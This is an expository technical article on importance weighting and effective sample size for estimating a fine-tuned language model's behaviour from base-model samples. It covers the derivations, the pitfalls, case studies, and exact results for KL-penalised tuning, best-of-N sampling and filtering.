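# Effective sample size when base-model samples are reweighted to a fine-tuned model

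## How responses from a base model are reweighted to stand for a tuned one

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers usually tune the model after its initial training, on example answers or with rewards, and this changes the probabilities. Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating how the tuned model behaves using only responses collected before tuning. Each response counts for more if the tuned model is more likely to produce it than the earlier model was, and for less if it is less likely. The method is much older than language models. Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, presents this use of it as "what-if simulation" and paraphrases a 1956 remark by Tukey and Trotter that any sample can come from any distribution.

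Here the base model is the model that produced the stored responses, and it may already have gone through several rounds of tuning. The tuned model is the one whose behaviour we want to estimate.

The usual reason to reweight is the cost of judging responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a setting where generating text is cheap but grading it, with human experts or by waiting for business results, is expensive. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) points out that available human ratings typically cover earlier models rather than the newer ones developers want to assess, and that testing a new model on live users is costly and risky. If raters have already graded several thousand answers from last month's model, reweighting would let developers use those grades to evaluate this month's. Reusing past results is similarly useful for agents, which are models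 that act over many steps with software tools, because a single run can take hours. Sometimes an evaluator cannot run the tuned model, but reweighting still requires its probabilities, so someone with access has to compute them.

### From next-token probabilities to whole responses

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, define a language model as a probability distribution over complete strings. The probability of a response y with tokens y1 to yT, given a prompt x, is the product of the next-token probabilities:

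π(y | x) = π(y1 | x) × π(y2 | x, y1) × … × π(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)

The last token must be the marker that ends the response. Without it, the product is the probability that a response begins with these tokens, which is larger than the probability of the complete response.

Tuning changes the factors in this product. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a program or another model scores them, and a parameter update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Both methods move probability from some responses to others.

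### The importance weight

Write π0 for the base model and π1 for the tuned model, and leave the prompt out of the notation, since both models receive the same one. The importance weight of a response is

w(y) = π1(y) / π0(y)

Let f(y) be any score of a response: a human rating, or 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it is not. The quantity of interest is the average of f over the tuned model's responses. The ordinary weighted estimate takes n responses from the base model, multiplies each score by the weight, and divides the total by n. Two lines show that its expected value is right:

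E0[w(y) f(y)] = Σ π0(y) × [π1(y) / π0(y)] × f(y)

= Σ π1(y) f(y) = E1[f(y)]

E0 and E1 are averages over the two models' responses, and the sums run over all responses. The base probability cancels, leaving the tuned model's average. Setting f to 1 everywhere in the same two lines shows that the weights average 1 under the base model.

A similar cancellation occurs for agent runs. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the model's tokens and of the environment's replies, such as search results or program output. Given the same history, each reply is equally likely with either model, so the reply probabilities cancel in the ratio and only the token probabilities remain in the weight.

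Language model training already uses this identity. Reinforcement learning systems often generate responses with a copy of the model that is some updates old and use weights to correct for the difference. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole responses. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the training loss on each supervised fine-tuning example by the same ratio. Much of the measured evidence on how weights behave in language models comes from training runs like these, in which the two models are often only a few updates apart.

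### A toy case with three responses

Suppose that only three responses to a prompt are possible, and that tuning has turned a rare one into the favourite.

| Response | Base probability | Tuned probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.60 | 60 |

An evaluator has 50 responses from the base model and wants to know how often the tuned model gives each answer. The base model answers C with probability 0.01, so the sample contains no C with probability 0.99^50, about 0.61. It contains exactly one C with probability 0.31 and more than one with probability 0.09. The table gives the weighted estimates for a typical sample without C (35 A, 15 B) and a typical sample with one C (35 A, 14 B, 1 C).

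| Response | True tuned probability | Estimate without C | Estimate with one C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.59 |

The estimates for A and B are accurate both times. The estimate for C is either zero or 1.20, which is impossible for a probability. With 50 responses it can't fall between those values, because each appearance of C adds 60/50. The estimate is still unbiased, since C appears on average 0.5 times per set of 50, and half of 1.20 is 0.60. But an evaluator who draws only one set doesn't get that average, and in three sets out of five the tuned model's most common answer is estimated to have zero probability. When C appears once, that one response holds three quarters of the total weight.

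The variance of the weighted estimate measures the loss. Re and colleagues write it as the mean of (w f)² under the base model, minus the square of the true value, all divided by n. For the frequency of C, this is (36 − 0.36)/50, which gives a standard deviation of 0.84. Fifty responses from the tuned model would give a standard deviation of 0.07. The evaluator would need about 7,400 responses from the base model to match that.

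The same method applies when there are more than three outcomes. Owen estimates the probability that a simulated software project of ten tasks runs past 70 days. The simulation drew each task's duration from a distribution stretched fourfold, to make long projects common, and then reweighted the projects to match the original distribution. Each project's weight was the product of ten ratios, one for each task. Out of 10,000 simulated projects, one carried 43% of the total weight. For a language model, a response's weight is a product with one ratio for each token.

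### Scoring a stored response

To find the weight of a stored response, an evaluator feeds the prompt and the full response to a model and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model generates nothing. This procedure is called teacher forcing, and it takes one pass over the text for each of the two models. The evaluator adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities and, as Landesberg and Narayan do, computes

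w(y) = exp[log π1(y) − log π0(y)]

The calculation uses log-probabilities because the probability of a long response is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The weight depends only on the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. If a response has a log-probability of −812.0 under the base model and −809.5 under the tuned one, its weight is exp(2.5), about 12.

Some services have a function that returns the log-probabilities of the tokens in a supplied text. Thinking Machines includes one in *SamplingClient*, part of its programming toolkit for training and running models, and it works with a base model or with saved weights from a training run. Many commercial models are available only through interfaces without such a function. Xiang and colleagues cite missing likelihoods as one reason they built an evaluation method that doesn't use importance weights.

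### What the samples and the probabilities must satisfy

The cancellation in the two-line proof fails for any response with a base probability of zero, because that response is never sampled. The base model must therefore give some probability to every response the tuned model can produce, which statisticians call the support condition. Owen notes that a gap does no harm where the score f is zero, but recommends full support as a "safe harbour" because it works for every score. Where the condition fails, the estimate leaves out the responses the base model cannot produce, however large the sample.

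In theory, two language models with the same vocabulary always meet the condition, because the function that turns a model's raw outputs into next-token probabilities never returns exactly zero. Sampler settings can break it. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) gives the formulas for the common ones. Temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so every token stays possible. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep and set the rest to zero.

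Such truncation is routine. NVIDIA recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for one model that it hosts. If each response in the toy case is a single token, a top-p of 0.95 removes C from the base model's output, because A and B add up to 0.99. The tuned model keeps all three answers under the same setting. The evaluator would then estimate the frequency of C as zero, no matter how many samples they drew.

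DeepSeek met this problem in reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that truncation gave the sampling model and the model in training different sets of available tokens, which violated the principles of importance sampling and destabilised training. DeepSeek's remedy was to record which tokens the sampler had kept at each step and restrict the model in training to the same ones. This restores the support condition, but an evaluator who copied it would learn about a tuned model limited to the base sampler's choices, which in the toy case means a tuned model that cannot produce C.

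The ratio must also use the probabilities that were used in sampling, and recorded values often differ from these. By default, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, returns log-probabilities computed from the model's raw output, before temperature or penalties are applied. A setting makes it return the processed values instead. In the toy case, suppose the base model sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Squaring and rescaling its probabilities leaves C with about 1 chance in 5,700, so the correct weight of C is about 3,400. An evaluator who used the recorded 0.01 would give C a weight of 60 and get, on average, an estimate of 0.01 for a response that the tuned model gives 60% of the time. The default values can also hide the effect of truncation. Wang and colleagues observe that when a model in training is compared with its own truncated sampler, these values give a ratio of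 exactly one, even though truncation has changed the sampling probabilities. Smaller errors arise even with matching settings, because generation and training typically run on separate systems whose probabilities for the same model differ slightly, as *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

Reasoning text raises the same issue. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and the sampled response includes both. The probability of the answer alone belongs to a different distribution. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) deliberately ignores both the reasoning and the temperature. It samples candidate programs under one prompt and reweights them to another using only the probability of the final block of code. These approximate weights performed on par with exact ones, and both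 needed far fewer input–output examples than equal weights did. This is some evidence that rough weights can be good enough for narrowing down a set of programs. Estimating how often a tuned model does something requires more accurate weights, as the temperature example shows.

### Three measures of the distance between the models

How badly the weights behave depends on how far apart the two models are, and three measures of that distance recur in this subject. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the base model is the average log-weight over the tuned model's responses. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. In the toy case:

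KL(π1 ‖ π0) = 0.10 ln(0.10/0.70) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.29) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.01) = 2.27 nats

Unless otherwise noted, "KL divergence" means this direction. Developers often limit it during reinforcement learning by subtracting a penalty proportional to it from the reward. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better performance in domains such as mathematics, so an evaluator cannot assume that a tuned model has stayed close to its base.

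The opposite direction averages over the base model's responses, with the ratio turned over:

KL(π0 ‖ π1) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.10) + 0.29 ln(0.29/0.30) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.60) = 1.31 nats

The reverse divergence is easy to estimate from base samples, and for the same reason it is a poor warning sign. C contributes 2.46 nats to the divergence of the tuned model from the base, but only −0.04 to the reverse. In the two 50-response samples above, the estimate of the reverse divergence is 1.35 nats without C and 1.27 with it, so an evaluator could hardly tell from this estimate whether the sample included the tuned model's most likely response.

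The chi-square divergence is the variance of the weights under the base model. Since the weights average 1, it equals the mean squared weight minus 1:

χ²(π1 ‖ π0) = 0.10²/0.70 + 0.30²/0.29 + 0.60²/0.01 − 1 = 35.3

C contributes 36 of the mean squared weight of 36.3. Squaring makes this measure much more sensitive than either KL divergence to responses that the tuned model favours and the base model rarely gives. For large samples, the mean squared weight determines the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted responses that the reweighted ones are equivalent to.

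## What effective sample size measures and leaves out

The effective sample size (ESS) of n weighted responses is

ESS = (w1 + … + wn)² / (w1² + … + wn²)

The effective sample size (ESS) is n when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest combined. In the toy sample of 35 A, 14 B and one C, the weights add up to 79.5 and their squares to 3,616, so the ESS is 79.5²/3,616, or about 1.7. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the ESS.

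There are two derivations of the formula, one from survey statistics and one from importance sampling, and they rest on different assumptions.

### Kish's derivation: unequal weights in surveys

Survey statisticians weight respondents because some groups had a higher chance of selection than others. They measure the resulting loss of precision with the design effect. Kalton, Brick and Lê's *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* defines this as the variance of a statistic under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. In 1965 Leslie Kish worked out the part of the design effect that comes from unequal weights alone.

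Suppose that the weights are fixed numbers and that the n scores are independent, each with the same variance σ². The weighted average then has variance

σ² × (w1² + … + wn²) / (w1 + … + wn)² = σ² / ESS

An unweighted average of m such scores has variance σ²/m, so the weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average of ESS scores. Kish's design effect is n divided by ESS, which equals 1 plus the relative variance of the weights (their variance divided by the square of their mean).

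*A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* explains that Kish had in mind weights that vary for reasons unrelated to precision. Uneven weights can also come from a deliberate and efficient design, such as a business survey that samples more heavily from industries that vary much more than others and weights the answers accordingly. Quantargo's *Kish design effect*, which documents a software version of Kish's formula, warns against using the formula for such samples.

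Reweighted responses violate every assumption in this derivation. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out that importance weights are random, that the weights and the score usually depend on the same thing, and that the score's variance differs between the two distributions. In the toy case, every response with a weight of 60 has the answer C.

### Kong's derivation: comparison with direct sampling

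In a 1992 technical report, Augustine Kong started from the question an evaluator would actually ask, which is how the weighted estimate compares with fresh samples. Kong considered the self-normalised estimate, which divides the total of w × f by the total of the weights. The quantity of interest is

true ESS = n × (variance of the average of n fresh scores) / (variance of the self-normalised estimate)

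Usually neither variance can be computed, so Kong used an approximation. Textbooks such as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) teach similar derivations, and Elvira and colleagues reconstruct Kong's, filling in the missing steps. Here μ denotes the tuned model's true average score.

The derivation begins by ignoring bias. A ratio of two random totals is biased. The bias shrinks faster than the random error as n grows, but it can be substantial with few samples.

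Next comes the delta method, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near its expected value. This gives

variance of the estimate ≈ E0[w² (f − μ)²] / n = E1[w (f − μ)²] / n

The third approximation splits the average of a product into a product of averages:

E1[w (f − μ)²] ≈ E1[w] × E1[(f − μ)²]

The approximation drops the covariance, over the tuned model's responses, between the weight and the squared distance of the score from its average. The score then no longer affects the result, because E1[(f − μ)²], the variance of a fresh score, cancels in the ratio. The approximation is good when heavily weighted responses have scores about as spread out as the others. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that the dropped term is not guaranteed to be small.

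Since E1[w] = E0[w²], what remains is

ESS ≈ n / E0[w²]

The last step replaces expected values with sample averages, which gives the familiar formula. Elvira and colleagues could not find this step in any published article, only in a 2010 blog post by Robert. They also object that the derivation assumes the weights average exactly 1 and later drops that assumption. This objection matters less for language models, because their correct weights average 1.

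### The chi-square identity and the floor at one

The mean squared weight is 1 plus the chi-square divergence, so the population ESS, which the computed value approaches with unlimited samples, is

population ESS = n / (1 + χ²(π1 ‖ π0))

In *ProxPI*, Im, Lim and Lee (2026) use this identity to study robot controllers. They caution that the chi-square divergence is not the exact variance of a self-normalised average. For 50 responses in the toy case, the population ESS is 50/36.3, or about 1.4.

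The computed ESS lies between 1 and n. The squared sum of the weights equals the sum of their squares plus cross products that cannot be negative, so dividing it by the sum of squares gives at least 1. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal, and the ratio is then n, its maximum. The quantity Kong set out to approximate has neither limit. It falls to zero when the estimate has infinite variance, which Owen lists among the hazards of importance sampling. It can exceed n when the reweighted base samples estimate the average score with less variance than n samples from the fine-tuned model would.

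The population ESS can also fall below 1. With 20 toy responses it is 0.55, but the ESS computed from a sample is never below 1, so a computed value near 1 means "one or less". *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an ESS of 1.0 for two treatment policies evaluated on 500 patients. A single patient held 494.2 of the total weight of 500 under one policy and 499.9 under the other. These figures can't show whether the data were worth one patient or a hundredth of one.

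### Whether an ESS of 100 is as good as 100 fresh samples

The toy case is simple enough that we can compare ESS with the true value of the data. For 1,000 base responses, the population ESS is 28. The table shows how many fresh responses would give the same variance, using the large-sample formula for the self-normalised estimate.

| Score | Fresh responses matching the ordinary weighted estimate | Fresh responses matching the self-normalised estimate |
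|---|---|---|
| 1 for A, otherwise 0 | 21,000 | 240 |
| 1 for B, otherwise 0 | 950 | 62 |
| 1 for C, otherwise 0 | 7 | 41 |
| 1 for every response | 0 | always exact |

The score for A is nonzero only where the weights are small. The base model gives this answer seven times as often as the tuned model does, so the evaluator sees it about 700 times instead of 100, and each occurrence changes the ordinary estimate very little. This estimate is as precise as one made from 21 times as many fresh samples from the tuned model. The self-normalised estimate loses most of this advantage because its denominator includes the total weight of C, which varies widely from one set of base samples to another.

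The score for C is nonzero only where the weights are large, so the ordinary estimate is even less accurate than the ESS suggests. With 50 base responses, it is equivalent to only a third of one fresh response, but a computed ESS can never be less than 1.

If every response scores 1, the correct estimate is 1. The ordinary estimate is then the average weight, which was 0.41 and 1.59 in the two 50-response samples of the toy case. The self-normalised estimate is exactly 1, however uneven the weights, because it divides their sum by itself. A single fresh response would also give exactly 1.

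The ESS is too low for all three answers in the self-normalised column, but it can also be far too high. Suppose tuning leaves a model almost unchanged, except that one harmful response becomes a hundred times more likely, going from 0.01% to 1%. Every other weight is about 0.99. With 10,000 base responses, the population ESS is about 5,050. But for estimating how often the tuned model gives the harmful response, those 10,000 are only as informative as about 100 fresh responses from the tuned model, because the harmful response appears in them once on average. The discarded covariance is large here because the one response with a heavy weight is also the one with an unusual score.

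Elvira and colleagues found both kinds of error when they estimated the mean of a standard normal distribution from samples of other normal distributions. When the sampling distribution had the wrong centre, the computed ESS was too high in every case, and the error grew with the distance between the centres. When it had the right centre but too much spread, the true ESS exceeded the number of samples over part of the range, and the computed ESS was sometimes too low. This contradicts a common belief that a low ESS always means the method is failing.

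Even when the ESS correctly gives the equivalent number of fresh samples, that number may be too small to answer the question. Elvira and colleagues also considered sampling directly from the target distribution, where all weights are 1 and the ESS is n. The relative error in estimating the probability of an extreme value still grew without limit as the value became more extreme. If a tuned model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 responses, a sample of 100 fresh responses has about a 90% chance of containing no misbehavior.

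### Related measures

Elvira and colleagues propose bringing the score back in by replacing each weight w in the formula with |f| × w. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) credits a version of this score-specific ESS to Owen, and an ESS function in CRAN's *Package {diagis}*, an add-on for the statistical language R, accepts the score as an input. In the toy sample with one C, the score-specific ESS is 35 for A, 14 for B and 1 for C. For scores that are never negative, it has a simple relation to the ordinary weighted estimate:

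estimated relative standard error ≈ √(1/score-specific ESS − 1/n)

That is 9% for A and 99% for C. In the harmful-response example, the score-specific ESS would be about 1 when the ordinary ESS is 5,050, so the score-specific ESS is a much better guide to that estimate. It still doesn't give the equivalent number of fresh samples. For example, 50 base responses estimate the frequency of A about as precisely as 1,050 fresh ones, but the score-specific ESS is 35. An evaluator also can't compute it before grading, because it requires the scores.

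The largest weight's share is that weight divided by the total. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) considers the reciprocal of this share as one of several alternatives to the ordinary ESS. In the toy sample, C holds 75% of the weight, so this alternative gives 1.3. The ordinary ESS always lies between this reciprocal and its square. If one response holds half the weight, for example, the ESS is between 2 and 4.

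Perplexity is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised weights. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) describes this whole family of measures in terms of entropy. Perplexity counts small weights more heavily than ESS does and is never lower than ESS. In the toy sample it is 4.1. For large samples, perplexity approaches n × exp(−KL), so it depends on the KL divergence as ESS depends on the chi-square divergence. For 50 toy responses, n × exp(−KL) is 5.2, while the population ESS is 1.4. A perplexity from one paper cannot be compared with an ESS from another, even if both are reported as "effective samples".

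Users of Markov chain methods also report an "effective sample size", but theirs accounts for correlation between samples rather than for importance weights. These methods draw each sample by modifying the previous one, so neighbouring samples resemble each other. The number measures how many independent draws the chain is equivalent to.

### Two cases with an ESS below one percent

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated a treatment policy that a reinforcement learning algorithm had learned from the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The doctors' choices take the place of the base model. Each patient's record contained only two decisions, with six treatment options. Even so, the ESS was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10^14. Rhee attributes the low ESS to rarely used treatments, such as an anticoagulant on its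 own, which doctors prescribed to only 2.5% of patients.

Rare treatments alone can hardly explain a weight that large. A policy's probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the doctors' actual choices for some patient must have had an estimated probability of about 10^−15 or less. With an ESS of 93.6, the largest weight can be at most about a tenth of the total. If both figures describe the same set of weights, the average weight was above 10^11, when correct weights average 1. This points to serious errors in the estimated probabilities of the doctors' choices. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the ESS, so it can't reveal errors of scale, and it makes sense to report the average weight next to it.

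Rhee rejected importance sampling because the ESS was 1/48 of a commonly recommended minimum, 10% of the sample. Neither Kish's derivation nor Kong's supports a percentage rule. In both, precision depends on the ESS itself, and 10% is 4,489 patients in Rhee's study but five responses in a sample of 50. Still, the decision was sound with weights like these. Rhee turned to fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict how patients would fare under the new policy, and initially found a small improvement over doctors (p = 0.048). Abandoning the weights had removed the error they caused, but the outcome measure still didn't account for how ill patients were on arrival. Once Rhee adjusted for this, the improvement was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29).

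Path-integral control, a method for steering robots and vehicles, can work with a low ESS. At each time step, the controller simulates many random variations of its current plan, gives each a weight that falls exponentially with its penalty score, and acts on the weighted average. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) tested the method on a simulated object that the controller had to bring to rest at a target. With 500 variations per step, the ESS averaged about 0.3%, or 1.5 variations, over 200 steps, but the object still settled near the target. Yoon and Kim regard such values as normal for this method because its weights are meant to concentrate on the plans with the lowest penalties.

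The number of variations still mattered. In a separate experiment without noise, the system was unstable with 10 or 20 variations per step, barely stable with 50 and comfortably stable with 200. The controller needs enough tries to find a good plan, but one or two good plans are enough, because at the next step it observes the object's new position and corrects its mistakes. *Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling* (2018) reports something similar in a search over a family of distributions. The first round came fairly close to the right distribution with an ESS of about 2, and later rounds drew new samples near it. An evaluator who estimates a tuned model's failure rate from stored responses has no such second round, so these successes are weak evidence that a low ESS is acceptable for that estimate.

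### Confidence intervals as an alternative

Dutta, Liu and Tang argued in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) that researchers read too much into ESS. Their field, off-policy evaluation, estimates how one model or policy would perform from data that another produced. Even within importance sampling, they argued, estimates with the same normalised weights can have very different variances, depending on how much the scores vary. Many evaluation methods, including Rhee's, also rely on a fitted model of outcomes, so an ESS computed from weights doesn't describe their error. The sepsis study likewise notes that its ESS of 1.0 is not a reliability threshold for its fitted estimate.

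Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting the width of a confidence interval, which means the same thing for every method. To check whether the intervals are reliable, they would run simulations with a known answer and count how often the intervals contain it.

The second part of the proposal is essential because an interval computed from badly skewed weights can be as misleading as the estimate. R-bloggers' *importance sampling with infinite variance* quotes Owen's warning that a bad variance estimate can hide a bad mean. In the three out of five toy sets that contain no C, the standard interval for C's frequency runs from 0 to 0, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value of 0.60 in at most 40% of sets. A simulation would reveal this immediately, but for a real tuned model the known answer has to come from fresh samples or from a simulated problem that resembles the real one. ESS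 is just as misleading here, since it is 25 in the typical sample without C only because the response with the large weight is missing.

The best argument for keeping ESS is that it needs only the weights, so an evaluator can compute it before paying anyone to grade a response, and the same value applies to every score. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, relied on it while improving Microsoft's support assistant. The system that produced the early logs usually took its preferred action and otherwise chose at random among the others. They calculated that with 20 possible actions and random choices 10% of the time, a new policy that agreed with the old one half the time would have an ESS of only 1% of the logged data. The low ESS resulted from a flaw in how the system collected data, and the remedy was to randomise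 among plausible actions. They also found that training new policies to stay closer to the logging policy could raise the ESS fivefold. This narrowed confidence intervals by a factor of √5, as expected from Kish's formula, with little effect on average reward.

In that setting, ESS and interval width moved together because the scores stayed much the same while the weights changed. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (Zenati, Bietti and colleagues, 2020) combines the two kinds of evidence in a protocol that uses importance-sampling diagnostics to discard unreliable evaluations and significance tests to judge whether a new policy improves on the old one.

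## How stronger optimisation lowers effective sample size: three cases that can be solved exactly

Developers can tune a model harder by relaxing the penalty that keeps it close to the base model, picking the best of more candidate answers, or filtering its training examples more strictly. Each method has a formula for the ideal tuned model, so we can calculate how the effective sample size (ESS) falls as the tuning gets stronger. In this section, ESS/n means the population ESS divided by the number of base responses, which equals 1/E0[w²].

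### Maximising reward with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward r(y) predicts how much people would like the response y. The developer looks for the model π that maximises

Eπ[r] − β KL(π ‖ π0)

where β is the price of moving away from the base model. A small β means strong tuning. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, finds the solution without calculus. Let M(t) be the average of exp(t r) over base responses, and consider the model

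π1(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / M(1/β)

Dividing by M(1/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the logarithms shows that, for any model π,

KL(π ‖ π0) = KL(π ‖ π1) + Eπ[r]/β − log M(1/β)

With this substitution the objective becomes β log M(1/β) − β KL(π ‖ π1). The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π1, so π1 is the unique optimum. It exists whenever M(1/β) is finite.

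Dymetman traces the result to statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and describes how researchers who tune language models largely rediscovered it. One early version, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), treats the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence.

The importance weight is exp(r/β)/M(1/β), and its mean square under the base model is M(2/β)/M(1/β)². Therefore

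ESS/n = M(1/β)² / M(2/β)

Suppose that the rewards of base responses follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ². Then M(t) = exp(mt + σ²t²/2), and

KL = σ²/(2β²)

ESS/n = exp(−σ²/β²) = exp(−2 KL)

Tuning raises the average reward by g = σ/β standard deviations, and ESS/n is exp(−g²). The effective sample size is therefore 37% of n for a gain of one standard deviation, 1.8% for two, and about 1/8,000 for three.

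Physicists who simulate particle fields use the same relation in another form. *Evaluating generative samplers for lattice field theory by scale* (2026) gives it as ESS/n = exp(−V), where V is the variance of the log-weights. This is exact only if the log-weights are normally distributed.

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the base model generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Some developers then train a model to imitate the selected responses, as Meta did for Llama 2.

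Assume that the reward is continuous, so ties never occur, and let u be the share of base responses that score below a given response. Over base responses, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's u falls below a given value only if all N candidates fall below it, which has probability u^N. The derivative of this probability is the weight:

w = N u^(N−1)

With N = 16, a response of median quality has a weight of 0.0005 and the very best responses have a weight close to 16. The average of log u over the winners is −1/N, which gives the KL divergence, and integrating w² gives the ESS:

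KL = log N − (N−1)/N

ESS/n = (2N−1)/N²

For large N, ESS/n is close to 2/N.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this KL formula is an upper bound. Researchers had treated it as exact for years. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), for example, used it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to place experiments with N as high as 60,000 at about 10 nats. The counterexample in the 2024 paper is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. The KL divergence for this model can't exceed log 2, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The paper also shows that the formula is accurate if every response is so improbable that N candidates rarely include a repeat, which is usual for long text.

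In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) gave conditions under which the KL formula is exact and derived a similar bound for the chi-square divergence. This bound implies that ESS/n is at least (2N−1)/N² when rewards tie. In the two-response example with N = 16, ESS/n is 50% and the lower bound is 12%.

### Keeping only the responses that pass a test

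Now suppose that a test accepts or rejects each response, and that the base model passes with probability p. The developer collects the passing responses and trains the model to imitate them. If the imitation is perfect, each passing response has a weight of 1/p and every other response has a weight of zero. Then

KL = log(1/p)

ESS/n = p

This is the only case where the ESS is an actual count of samples from the tuned model. If an evaluator has 1,000 base responses and 100 of them pass, those 100 are independent samples from the tuned model.

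Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this filtered model is the limit of the KL-penalised optimum as β approaches zero, for a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. With a larger β the tuned model still fails sometimes. If it passes with probability q, then

ESS/n = 1 / [q²/p + (1−q)²/(1−p)]

Raising the pass rate from 10% to 90% takes a β of 0.23 and leaves an ESS/n of 12%. Raising it to 100% lowers ESS/n only slightly further, to 10%.

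No tuned model with the same two pass rates can have a higher ESS, whatever the training method. The average weight among the passing base responses must be q/p, and the average squared weight is lowest when those weights are all equal. The same reasoning applies to the failing responses. Measuring the two pass rates is therefore enough to set an upper limit on the ESS.

The test may also be noisy, as when a human rater approves the same response only some of the time. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating successes produces a chi-square divergence equal to the relative improvement in the success rate. For whole responses, ESS/n is therefore the old success rate divided by the new one. If imitation raises the approval rate from 40% to 60%, ESS is two thirds of n. In Russo's example where imitation barely helps, the model chooses between two actions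 that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitation raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, and ESS/n stays at 99.99%.

### The three methods at equal KL

The table shows each method from weak to strong tuning.

| Method | Setting | KL (nats) | Population ESS of 10,000 base responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, normal reward | β = 2σ | 0.13 | 7,788 |
| | β = σ | 0.50 | 3,679 |
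| | β = σ/2 | 2.00 | 183 |
| | β = σ/3 | 4.50 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-N | N = 2 | 0.19 | 7,500 |
| | N = 16 | 1.84 | 1,211 |
| | N = 256 | 4.55 | 78 |
| | N = 1,000 | 5.91 | 20 |
| Pass/fail filter | p = 0.5 | 0.69 | 5,000 |
| | p = 0.1 | 2.30 | 1,000 |
| | p = 0.01 | 4.61 | 100 |
| | p = 0.001 | 6.91 | 10 |

At a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats, the KL-penalised model leaves one effective response, while the other two methods leave 78 and 100. The gap is smaller but still large at 1.835 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-16. The next table compares the three methods at this divergence for the same normally distributed reward, with a filter that keeps the top 16% of responses.

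| Method | ESS/n | Largest possible weight | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2.5% | unlimited | 1.92 standard deviations |
| Best-of-16 | 12.1% | 16 | 1.77 |
| Top 16% | 16.0% | 6.3 | 1.52 |

The KL penalty yields the most reward for a given KL divergence. It does so by giving very large weights to the best responses, which lowers the effective sample size.

All three tuned models are KL-penalised optima, each for a different reward. The best-of-N weight can be written as N × exp[(N−1) log u], which is the optimal weight for the reward log u with 1/β equal to N−1. The filter is the limiting optimum for a pass/fail reward. The three rewards differ at the top of their distributions. A normal reward has no maximum, log u cannot exceed zero, and a pass/fail reward gives the same top score to every response that the filtered model can produce.

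Two models can be close in KL divergence and still have very different ESS, because a few rare responses with huge weights have little effect on KL. Some theoretical work emphasises how similar best-of-N and the KL-penalised optimum are, but closeness in KL does not show that their ESS is similar. Mroueh bounds the KL divergence between them for bounded rewards, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the per-token limit of this divergence for long responses.

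### A ceiling without a floor

KL does limit the ESS from above. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

KL = E1[log w] ≤ log E1[w] = log E0[w²]

and therefore

ESS/n ≤ exp(−KL)

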